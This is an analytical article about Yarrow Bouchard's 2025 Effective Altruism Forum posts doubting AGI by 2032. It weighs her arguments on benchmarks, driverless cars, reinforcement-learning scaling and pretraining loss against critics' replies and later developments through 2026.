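# The debate over Yarrow Bouchard's skepticism about near-term AGI on the Effective Altruism Forum

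## What Bouchard claimed and why the Forum was arguing about it in 2025

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, AI that can do whatever a human mind can do. People have long disagreed about how soon anyone will build it, and in 2025 they argued about it intensely on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many people there had short "timelines", meaning they expected AGI within a few years, and thought the movement should change its priorities to match. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Forum, strongly disagreed with their forecasts. She put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand, and argued for this in a series of posts between April and December 2025.

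Bouchard, whose pronouns are she/her or they/them, says in her Forum profile that she became interested in effective altruism before it had that name and later helped run a university group. She also writes on Substack. She does not present herself as an AI researcher, and in one post she refers readers to a video by someone "with better credentials".

### The Forum and LessWrong

Forum readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the total, called karma, appears beside each. Comments also have a separate agreement vote, so a reader can upvote a well-made argument and still reject its conclusion, though people do not always keep the two votes separate. Scores change as people vote, so any figure shows only how voters had received a piece of writing by the time it was recorded, and is very weak evidence of whether the writing was right.

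Many of the same people read and write on LessWrong, an older forum of the "rationalist" community where AI risk is a regular topic. William MacAskill (2025), a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, wrote in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that LessWrong was "a much stronger option" for anyone who wanted good intellectual engagement with a blog post. In the same essay, he quoted a list of well-known AI safety people who had posted or commented on the EA Forum, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Neel Nanda and Ajeya Cotra. Bouchard disliked the overlap and complained in *Yarrow's Quick takes* that LessWrong's culture had "almost completely taken over" that of effective altruism.

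Bouchard's traceable exchanges took place on the EA Forum rather than LessWrong, though some were with people who write on both. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher in Boston who studies the brain's algorithms, was the most persistent of them.

### The turn towards AGI

Three documents give a fair idea of the views Bouchard was arguing against. Their claims are rather different but easy to confuse.

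The most vivid forecast of near-term AGI, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 3 April 2025. It tells a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems to speed up its own AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the text to make it readable. In the story, OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster in early 2026 than it could without AI help, and three times as fast by January 2027. Over the rest of 2027, the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at all tasks, although Kokotajlo and colleagues thought this stretch could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster.

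Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was the writers' most likely year when it was published, and that their medians, the years by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year because the forecast has a long tail, with some of the probability spread over the following decades.

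80,000 Hours, an effective altruist career advice organisation, published a more cautious case. Its co-founder, Benjamin Todd, asked whether AGI before 2030 was really plausible, given how confident the heads of the leading AI companies had become. He looked at what had been driving progress and how long those drivers could last. He concluded that AGI by then was not guaranteed, but that one could make "a surprisingly good argument" for it.

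In his essay, posted on 10 October 2025, MacAskill wrote that AI had advanced much faster than most people expected, and that EA should make it part of its identity to help the transition to a post-AGI society go well. This meant working on problems such as the welfare of AI systems, the risk of AI-enabled coups and the governance of space, alongside global health, animal welfare and pandemic prevention. He suggested that perhaps half of EA's online debate should be about the transition. He gave no date for AGI and said there was "a reasonable chance" that better-than-human AI would not arrive within ten years. An archived copy shows the essay at 477 points, roughly ten times the score of Bouchard's most popular post on AGI.

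### Five posts, April to December

Bouchard, who then signed herself Yarrow, published her first post, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* (Yarrow, 2025), three days after *AI 2027*. She predicted that on that date AGI would neither exist nor be imminent. She listed her reasons in a line or two each: AI systems did badly on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people can solve; most surveyed experts expected a longer wait; AI had had little visible effect on productivity; and driverless cars had disappointed. She also thought that AGI would need deep scientific discoveries, and saw no sign that any were close. She gave no probability for her prediction. In the archived copy, the post has 35 points and a long thread of replies.

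Bouchard (2025) made her case more fully in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, published on 16 October, six days after MacAskill's essay. She criticized large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, which developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next and then train further for particular tasks. She argued that scores on standard tests overstated these models' abilities, that they had performed poorly on paid work, and that making them bigger would not fix their underlying faults. She chose a seven-year horizon because many people in effective altruism seemed to expect AGI in two to seven years.

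On 8 November, Bouchard narrowed her argument to learning. In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (Bouchard, 2025), previously titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", she argued that general intelligence is, or at least requires, the ability to learn quickly from little new data, and that a large stock of slowly acquired skills does not add up to it. "Scaling" here means improving AI by adding computing power and data while keeping broadly the same methods.

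Her main example was AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II. It first learned by imitating records of human games, then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself using reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards for success. For comparison, Bouchard used a deliberately high estimate of human practice, assuming someone who plays sixteen hours a day from birth and becomes a professional only at 35. That is about 23 years of playing time, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much. The arithmetic is correct, and the example clearly illustrates a gap in data efficiency, or how few examples a learner needs to pick up a skill. But AlphaStar is not an LLM, so the ratio can't simply be applied to LLMs.

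A post of 22 November set out what she thought was missing. It named six unsolved research problems:

1. hierarchical planning, or breaking a task into nested smaller tasks;
2. continual learning, where a system goes on learning after its makers release it;
3. learning from video as LLMs learn from text;
4. data efficiency;
5. generalization, or coping with what the training data did not cover;
6. reliability.

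Bouchard wrote that LLMs had made no progress on any of these problems, and that AGI would require solving all of them. She thought nobody could predict how long that would take, but that five to ten years was very unlikely to be enough. She declined to guess further, saying it seemed impossible to choose between 30 years and 120.

In the last post of the series, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, published on 5 December, Bouchard (2025) predicted that the boom in AI investment would end in a crash. She asked people in effective altruism to treat the crash as a reason to rethink their belief in imminent AGI, and called the post a time capsule. It is also where she made it plainest that she disputed only when AGI would arrive. She wrote that AGI was possible in principle and that science would probably get there if it continued to progress, and she had blogged about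 its historic importance as far back as 2015.

She was still writing about AI in October 2026, but nearly all the arguments that drew the most substantial replies are in these posts and their comment threads.

### A strict definition and very small numbers

"AGI" has no agreed meaning, and a forecast is hard to judge until one knows what would count as a hit. In the October post Bouchard defined it as a system that can think, plan, learn and solve problems as humans do, with at least human-level performance on each of four counts:

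1. data efficiency, so that if a person can learn something from one example, the system can too;
2. reliability, so that if people get a task right 99.999% of the time, the system does at least as well;
3. adaptability to new problems and situations, including ones for which it has had no training examples;
4. the ability to produce new and creative ideas.

She argued that only a system like this could plausibly automate all human labour or take over the world, the prospects that made AGI matter to the Forum.

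Her forecasts got more extreme as the autumn went on. In October she gave AGI "significantly less than a 0.1% chance" within seven years, and said it was less likely than Jill Stein, a minor-party candidate, winning the US presidency. She added that she was more than 95% confident in this, but later agreed that the second probability was redundant. On 8 November she put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly under 1 in 1,000, and said her real best guess might be under 1 in 10,000. In an edit dated 28 November she changed the forecast to significantly less than 1 in 5,000, or 0.02%, before the end of 2034. She made the change because she had looked for a better-grounded figure for a long-shot presidential candidate, not because of any news about AI. The figure she found was from 2016, when the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave the independent Evan McMullin about 1 chance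 in 5,000. In a later comment she lowered her forecast to "much less than 0.01%" within the next decade.

These numbers differ from other people's partly because Bouchard defines AGI differently. Her definition requires a system to meet all four criteria at once, so an AI that proves theorems better than any mathematician but needs a thousand examples where a person needs one would not qualify. Scott Alexander uses a looser test in *My AI Opinions*, where he counts as AGI any AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2034. Bouchard herself wrote about a survey in which AI researchers' even-odds date moved from 2047 to 2116 when the question was worded differently.

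How much of the gap can the definition explain? Suppose that any system meeting Bouchard's standard would also meet Alexander's. Then

P(strict AGI by 2034) = P(loose AGI by 2034) × P(strict AGI by 2034, given loose AGI by 2034).

If the first factor is Alexander's 50%, the second would have to be below 1 in 2,500 to bring the product under 0.02%. One would have to be almost certain that AI able to do nine-tenths of office work would still fall short on one of the four counts at the end of 2034. The definition can't plausibly explain most of the disagreement, which comes mainly from Bouchard's view that the AI of 2025 was bad at real jobs and would not soon become good at them.

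### The two halves of her case

Her forecast rests on the claims that current methods will not scale to AGI and that no new method will get there in time. People who replied mostly attacked these claims separately. She needs both because AGI could come by either route. Its total probability can be below one in a thousand only if the probability of each route is too.

She focused mostly on the claim about scaling and gave five reasons for it in the November post. First, continuing to scale reinforcement learning would soon require impossible amounts of electricity. Second, learning from video is a research problem that more computing power does not solve. Third, the data for many skills do not exist. For instance, there are almost no recordings of psychotherapy sessions, because they are private. Fourth, most human work involves adapting to change with little evidence. Fifth, she thought the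 models generalize poorly even when text is plentiful and the task does not change.

She gave the claim about new methods only a few sentences in October. She wrote that some paradigm beyond LLMs, a different basic approach to building AI, would eventually do better, but nobody knew what it was. Even if someone found it soon, she thought it "extremely unlikely" to go from conception to working AGI in seven years. Her only supporting argument was that if AGI needs as much computation as a human brain, and if a common estimate of the brain's needs is right, running a single copy would take one of the world's top supercomputers, which most researchers with an untested idea could not get. She conceded that estimates of the brain's computation vary enormously. In a footnote to the November post, she wrote that her point about learning from video was that "we have no idea when it will be solved".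 Such uncertainty is a good reason to distrust anyone's confident date, but a much weaker reason to put the chance of success within seven years below one in a thousand.

Another position falls between the two claims. In April Byrnes reported talking to a couple of dozen AI safety researchers at an EA conference in the San Francisco Bay Area. Most wanted to defend a weaker claim than pure scaling, that today's kind of model would reach AGI with modifications nobody had yet invented. Bouchard allowed in November that new fundamental ideas within deep learning might one day fix its poor generalization, so her forecast has to rule out this mixed route as well. Byrnes thought that route would fail too. He agreed with her that LLMs would not become AGI, and his objection to the October post was only about how soon something else might do so. The objection scored 71 points and the post 24.

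## Whether test scores and practical work showed progress towards AGI

Bouchard and her critics disagreed about how fast the same AI systems were improving because they measured different things. In April 2025 Bouchard, who then went by Yarrow, wrote that progress did not look like a fast exponential trend, "faster than Moore's law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Among OpenAI's models, she saw only a moderate improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and another from GPT-4 to o3-mini.

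### The April argument about trends

Ben West replied within a few hours with a graph from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. West said the time horizon was doubling about four times every two years, a roughly 16-fold increase, compared with one doubling under Moore's law.

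A commenter called titotal was wary of relying on the graph, writing that almost any expert would call the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 bigger than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which the graph did not show. Another commenter, Peter, thought the answer depended on what the experts were asked. Peter said they would probably name a recent model if asked which had done most for coding. Peter added that an infant who becomes a toddler arguably makes a bigger leap than a student who finishes a doctorate, but only the student can then do research.

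Yarrow replied with scores on ARC-AGI-2, the visual puzzles from her original list of reasons. Every GPT model from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5 had scored 0.0%, and only two of OpenAI's newer "reasoning" models had got above zero, both below 5%. She said a chart of the GPT models would be mostly a flat line. West answered that exponential growth from a tiny base looks just like that. He compared OpenAI's o1, at 0.8%, with its successor o3, at 4%, about a year later:

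4 ÷ 0.8 = 5, and log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 doublings in a year.

West rounded his figure down to two doublings a year and called this four times the pace of Moore's law, which is one doubling every two years. He also said that forecasting from so few data points seemed "cursed".

Bouchard conceded that she hadn't thought the comparison through. But she pointed out that someone who eats one sandwich today and two tomorrow is also far outpacing Moore's law, and that growth matters only if it continues. West then asked what she had meant her original sentence to imply, since nearly everyone already agreed that AGI by 2030 would need growth faster than Moore's law. She reworded it to say that progress was not fast enough to prepare the way for an "intelligence explosion", a runaway improvement in AI, within about five years. This was closer to what she meant but harder to check, because it no longer included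 a rate to compare with data.

West's trend has held up well since. In the second half of 2025, the best models had a horizon of roughly two hours, which would grow to eight hours after another year at his rate. By December 2026, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The graph's 50% success threshold is a weakness that helps Bouchard's case, though, because few employers would accept work that fails half the time. In a later exchange with her, a reader estimated that requiring 99.9% success would shrink a two-hour horizon to about four seconds. Bouchard added that the tasks were very narrow, so arguing from progress on longer tasks to AGI would take several more steps.

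### ARC-AGI-2 and the Turing test

The commenter calebp thought the ARC-AGI-2 scores were weak evidence either way, since test makers often pick tasks because AI is bad at them, and this test had been out for only a few weeks. Yarrow replied that the release date shouldn't matter to a system that could really generalize, and that needing to train a model specially for the puzzles would itself show a weakness. She quoted François Chollet, who created the puzzles, describing the first version as the most basic test of "fluid intelligence" he could make. She also wanted other researchers to build more tests of things that people almost always get right and AI almost always gets wrong.

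She also said in advance how she would interpret scores on ARC-AGI-2. A high score would show "incremental progress toward AGI", and continued failure over several years would show slow progress or none. Even a score of 100% would not show that a system was AGI.

On 17 October, Byrnes mentioned in passing that people no longer talked about the Turing test because AI had so obviously surpassed it. In this test, a judge converses with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Bouchard disagreed. She imagined a panel of competent judges asking questions for hours, and saw no reason they couldn't send the contestants ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. She wrote that people could solve nearly all of these, while the best AI systems were "under 30%". In an even harder version, the machine would have to pass as a remote office worker for three months, communicating by Slack and email.

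Byrnes replied that with modest work and money, a researcher could already pass any version of the Turing test that someone in 2010 would have found reasonable. He agreed that ARC-AGI-2 could distinguish a person from a 2025 LLM, but thought the rest of their disagreement was about definitions. He left the last word to Bouchard, who pointed out that Alan Turing's paper has the judge pose a chess problem, and that the philosopher Daniel Dennett had insisted in 1985 that judges be free to ask anything.

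Her example was soon out of date. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) gave o3 a score of 3%. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). That is five doublings in eighteen months, faster than the rate in West's rough calculation.

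By the standard Bouchard set in April, the ARC-AGI results are incremental progress towards AGI. They are awkward for her because she had singled out these puzzles. In November 2025 she called the vast majority of benchmarks "almost completely meaningless" as measures of progress towards AGI, with the ARC-AGI tests as perhaps the sole exception.

calebp argued that low scores on puzzles chosen to defeat AI were weak evidence against progress towards AGI. If so, high scores are weaker evidence for it once developers have had a year and a half to work on that kind of puzzle. Results on the next version, *ARC-AGI-3*, make that preparation a less convincing explanation for the high scores. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100%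 on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

### How much practice a machine needs

Bouchard's deeper objection was that a high score does not show how much training went into it. Her example was AlphaStar, which had practised StarCraft II thousands of times more than any human professional. She thought this mattered because opponents change. The game's top league has only about 200 players in each region, so the best of them met AlphaStar repeatedly. Some suspected that these players had learned to exploit its habits, causing its win rate to level off. AlphaStar was not learning from those games, and even if it had been, it learned too slowly to catch up in a realistic number of them. She thought AlphaStar would have the advantage in a short match but would lose it to a human over a hundred games in a month.

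Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, told Bouchard that her bar for AGI was "too high", since AI could automate all human labour with less data efficiency than her definition required. A company can spread a huge training cost over millions of copies of a trained system, but it has to train each human worker separately.

Bouchard answered that driverless cars seemed to show the opposite. Since new situations come up all the time in most work, she asked how a system that can't grasp a new idea could replace a scientist or a journalist. Another commenter developed Sempere's point. He wrote that AI was a hundred times faster and a thousand times cheaper than he was, so it could use brute force where a person would need insight, just as a plane can fly without flapping its wings. He suggested that it could translate every mathematics paper into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of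 a proof, then collect all the open problems and try to solve them by combining old results. It could also re-read every clinical trial and rank treatments by cost and effect.

Bouchard replied that these would be useful but would not amount to automating all labour, and she asked why LLMs hadn't done them already. She was right that automating all labour is a very demanding standard. Brute force can achieve little in fields with little data, such as psychotherapy. But much of what worried people on the Forum, including AI that speeds up AI research, would not require automating every job.

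### Driverless cars

Both sides kept returning to the example of driverless cars. One commenter told Bouchard that systems supposedly unable to handle novelty already drove far more safely than people. She answered that a parked car is perfectly safe too. The commenter then linked a safety study that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had published in a journal, and argued that the company had automated a significant amount of labour without anything like AGI. Bouchard welcomed the disclosure, but warned that the comparison with human drivers might be unfair if Waymo kept to safer streets. She also thought a technology that could really do the job would have spread widely, because the commercial opportunity was so large.

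Bouchard returned to the subject on 28 December 2025 in *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*. Waymo had about 2,000 cars in commercial service that August, up from about 600 five years earlier, although it had signed deals in 2018 for as many as 82,000. Its cars drove only on approved streets and, when they were stuck, called a remote worker, who might choose a lane or draw a path for them. Bouchard relied heavily on Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving AI from 2017 to 2022 and said in October that the problem was nowhere near finished.

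The debate also covered whether a taxi with remote help counts as automated labour. Bouchard could find no staffing figures for Waymo, but a spokesperson for Cruise, a competitor that has since closed, cited a ratio in 2023 of one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. If assistants earned twice a taxi driver's wage, as one reader allowed, their pay would be 10% to 13% of what the drivers would have cost. Bouchard objected that this left out the engineers. She put the current ratio at one engineer for every one or two cars, and thought it might have to fall to one for every thousand or more.

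The reader's arithmetic is enough to show that those cars no longer need most of the human labour of driving, but Bouchard's figures show that they did little of the country's driving in 2025. In *Invitation for bets* she offered to bet small sums, for charity, against 100,000 "Level 5" cars being in use in North America within three years. A Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere and in any conditions that a person could. Waymo's fleet in August 2025 was a fiftieth of the 100,000 in her bet, and its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, described its cars as Level 4, which means they can drive themselves only within set limits.

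### Who writes the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. In October, Bouchard listed this among predictions that had turned out "dead wrong". A commenter, Rasool, pointed out that Amodei now claimed AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Bouchard replied that the forecast had been about all code, not just code at those companies.

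Another commenter, niplav, found the original interview and quoted it at length. Amodei had introduced the forecast with the words "what we are finding", which niplav took as a sign that he was talking about Anthropic. Bouchard thought the phrase meant only "we are learning", and noted that Amodei began his defence by admitting that some people thought he had been wrong. If he had meant only Anthropic's code, he could have said that he was right. Her reading is more natural, and on that reading he missed his deadline.

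A month later she added that, going by Amodei's full remarks, the figure was below 90% even at Anthropic. Rasool linked to a detailed LessWrong critique of the number, and she thanked him.

By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, so Amodei got the date wrong but was much closer on the direction. In the same interview, he had expected programmers to keep deciding what a program should do and whether its design was secure.

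It is less clear how much useful software all this code has produced. In October Bouchard had cited a METR study in which programmers using an AI assistant became 19% less productive. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). This fits Bouchard's complaint that impressive activity kept failing to produce economic results, although a 30% rise in releases is still sizeable.

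### New ideas

Bouchard made her boldest claim about existing systems in November 2025, when she wrote that LLMs had produced trillions of words without one correct and novel idea in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field. She doubted that even a million times more data and computing power would lead to one.

David Mathers, who has a doctorate in philosophy and works at the Forecasting Research Institute, offered a counterexample in the comments. He had asked Anthropic's model Claude about an idea he had once considered turning into a paper, and it produced a clever objection that he hadn't thought of and was fairly sure nobody had published. Bouchard replied that she didn't think anything he had said about AI was true. His example was weak evidence to a sceptic because nobody else could easily check it.

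Mathematics was a clearer test. In the October thread, the commenter who had proposed the brute-force method said he would "bet a lot of money" that within two years AI would do exactly what he had described for mathematics. Bouchard thought mathematicians were using LLMs as a search engine and having the ideas themselves. She said she would change her mind if an LLM could read the literature and come up with new proofs when told to, because she would count that as a novel idea.

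In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science (September 2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

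Neither case is quite what Bouchard described. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. But Bouchard claimed there were no examples at all, and by December there were many. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, when the previous record was four in a year. Given these results, the claim that LLMs cannot produce new ideas is no longer tenable.

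Bouchard can still fairly point out that mathematics is an unusually favourable subject for AI. A computer can check a proof, so a system can make millions of attempts and learn which ones worked. In October she complained that benchmarks covered only work that software could mark automatically, and that most intellectual work can't be marked that way.

### Paid work and reliability

As evidence of progress, Bouchard most wanted to see AI doing jobs. In April she proposed to calebp measuring the profit that users of AI make by replacing human labour. When calebp pointed to OpenAI's fast-growing revenue, she replied that this was the seller's revenue, not its customers' profit. The best evidence she could find was a study of customer support agents, in which the least skilled gained most from AI help, while the most skilled gained little and did slightly worse on customer satisfaction. By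 October she was writing that, judged by economic usefulness, it was closer to the truth to say that "LLMs can do almost nothing".

That was a reasonable description at the time. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), introduced the same month, gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). That result is much harder to dismiss than a score on a puzzle or an exam, because clients had paid people to do these projects. However, the index doesn't measure profit, and the model still fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects.

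The wider economy has been slower to show an effect. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026) reported that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years.

Bouchard's criticism has held up best on reliability. Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) built *Humanity's First Exam* much as she had suggested in April. Its 544 questions are easy for people and were developed from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of each question. Most errors were in visual perception, where more reasoning time helped far less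 than it did with text.

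## Whether scaling or a new method could produce AGI within seven years

In October 2025 Bouchard argued that scaling, the main driver of AI improvement, was running out. She pointed to reports that OpenAI's staff were disappointed with their own models, and to GPT-5, which she thought was not much better than its predecessors. Epoch AI, a research group, had also estimated that developers would run out of training data around 2028, and expected costs to slow the growth in computing power. Three weeks after making her argument, Bouchard called further scaling "physically impossible".

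### Ord's estimate

She based that phrase on a calculation by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (20 October 2025), Ord estimated how much more computing power it would take to keep improving LLMs through reinforcement learning (RL).

Ord was writing about reasoning models, which developers train with RL to work through a problem before answering. Developers can use more computing power to improve such a model by doing more RL or by letting the finished model think for longer. OpenAI had published charts showing how each affected its model o1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition. With 100 times more thinking, the score rose from about 20% to 80%, but with 100 times more RL it rose only from about 33% to 66%. Ord inferred that going from 20% to 80% through RL would take a 10,000-fold increase, which is twice as many factors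 of ten as longer thinking required. A later chart covering both o1 and o3 agreed fairly well, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL.

Ord then compared RL with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had used about 100 times more computing power for pretraining than the last. He cited two estimates that a model would need about 1,000 times more thinking to get the same benefit. Since RL needs twice as many factors of ten,

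100-fold pretraining ≈ 10³-fold thinking ≈ (10³)² = 10⁶-fold RL.

He estimated that companies had already increased the computing power used for RL about a million-fold. They could afford to because RL had started as a tiny part of the cost of training. But a chart from xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had used as much computing power for RL as for pretraining. From there, another million-fold increase would multiply the total cost of training by about a million. xAI would have to replace each of the 200,000 chips in its data centre with five new data centres of the same size, and use five years' worth of the world's electricity.

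Ord called his conversion "an educated guess" and based it mostly on one company's charts, but his conclusion doesn't depend on a precise figure. Even if he overestimated the computing power needed by a factor of 100, a GPT-sized gain from RL alone would still take 10,000 times as much as was used to train Grok 4.

### From "infeasible" to "physically impossible"

Ord concluded that a gain of this size from more RL "looks infeasible". Bouchard presented this as a physical impossibility, but the obstacles Ord described were money and construction, and no law of physics rules out a million data centres. She also wrote that the gain would be modest and that users might not notice it, whereas Ord meant something like the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In a footnote, she wrote that a second million-fold increase would need a trillion data centres and a third would need a quintillion, and she warned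 against implicitly assuming "the energy of billions of galaxies". She had not worked out how much RL AGI would require, and later said that she had mentioned the galaxies for emphasis.

On 13 November, David Mathers commented on her post that he also doubted any realistic amount of scaling would produce AGI with current techniques, but he objected to her writing as if someone had proved it. Companies could plainly scale further, he argued, which was why they were spending "eyewatering sums" on data centres, and he expected them to run out of money before they hit a physical limit. He added that nobody could say whether AGI needed more computing power than was attainable, because nobody had worked out how much it needed. Mathers also cited Epoch AI's view that quite a lot of recent progress had come from better algorithms, which get more out of the same computing power. That kind of progress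 could continue even if scaling stopped.

Bouchard then claimed, more narrowly, that if Ord's calculation was correct, it was "very close to an absolute certainty" that companies would not scale RL by this much before the end of 2030. She is surely right, but AGI might not need so much RL. She also maintained that no amount of scaling could solve the problems of generalization, data efficiency, continual learning and learning from video. If so, Ord's estimate hardly matters to her case, and the important question is the one Mathers raised about better algorithms.

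### Pretraining after the plateau

Bouchard thought RL was nearly the only stage of training left to improve, which made Ord's estimate matter more. She cited Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, as saying that pretraining had reached a plateau, and Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic's focus had moved to RL. She granted that companies could still run their models for longer on each question, but they would have to pay for the extra computation every time.

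A year later OpenAI released measurements that bear directly on the plateau. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), published the pretraining loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to the fourth. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the i-th word of a text that is N words long, then

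loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ.

In practice, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it measures the same thing on another scale.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. OpenAI had measured these losses on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of the models' training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

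The same data partly support Bouchard's premise. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noticed that GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Apart from GPT-4.5, a larger model, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. So there had been something like a plateau at OpenAI when Bouchard was writing, but she was wrong to expect it to last.

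The reason the loss began to fall so much faster is less clear. The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power in quick succession. If that is right, the pace should slow once OpenAI has caught up. Ord worried that the curve's shape came from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI admits that its sample of code was small, although Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve. In December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls. With two companies reporting better pretraining, it is hard to argue that the method had stopped producing gains, even if the sevenfold acceleration proves temporary.

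Later evidence also supports Mathers's point about algorithms. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz wrote that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research seemed to come from using computing power more efficiently. Limits on electricity or chips therefore constrain AI less than Bouchard assumed.

### What a falling loss shows about generalization

Bouchard could accept all this and still argue that LLMs don't generalize. She did not count it as generalization when a model could do more only because it had trained on more. OpenAI's test code was new to the models, so a lower loss does show that they had learned something that applied to text they hadn't seen. But new code from a software company is probably a lot like the code they trained on, so predicting it well is very weak evidence that a model could pick up an unfamiliar job from a few examples.

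Loss is also an imperfect guide to accuracy, because it depends on how confident a model is as well as how often it is right. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Suppose one model gets 60% of yes-or-no questions right and always gives its answer a probability of 60%, while another gets 70% right but always gives its answer a probability of 95%. The second model is more accurate but has a higher loss, 0.93 compared with 0.67.

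Pretraining loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Because abilities rose while the loss stayed flat, a fall in the loss doesn't show how much they have improved. Tests made of unfamiliar problems, such as ARC-AGI-3, are much better evidence about generalization.

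### Seven years from an obscure paper

Steven Byrnes skipped most of Bouchard's October post because he already agreed that LLMs would not become AGI. He objected only to her claim that a new paradigm was "extremely unlikely" to become working AGI within seven years. His comment, posted on 17 October 2025, is the highest-voted in the archived thread.

Byrnes asked Bouchard to imagine being told in 2018 that an AI paradigm almost nobody took seriously, with only a research paper or two behind it, would attract hundreds of billions of dollars and 40,000 papers within seven years. The best AI of 2018 could not pass an eighth-grade science test, but the new systems would pass PhD qualifying exams in every field and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. He thought she would have called that extremely unlikely too, even though LLMs went on to do it.

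He concluded that she should have "wider error bars", though his own view was more extreme. He thought superintelligence would seem to come almost out of nowhere, and that the next paradigm could develop faster than LLMs had because researchers now had far more computing power, better software and more expertise. He also thought the human brain needs much less computation than an LLM, which would remove her one supporting argument. But he told her she could reject these opinions and still accept the weaker argument for wider error bars.

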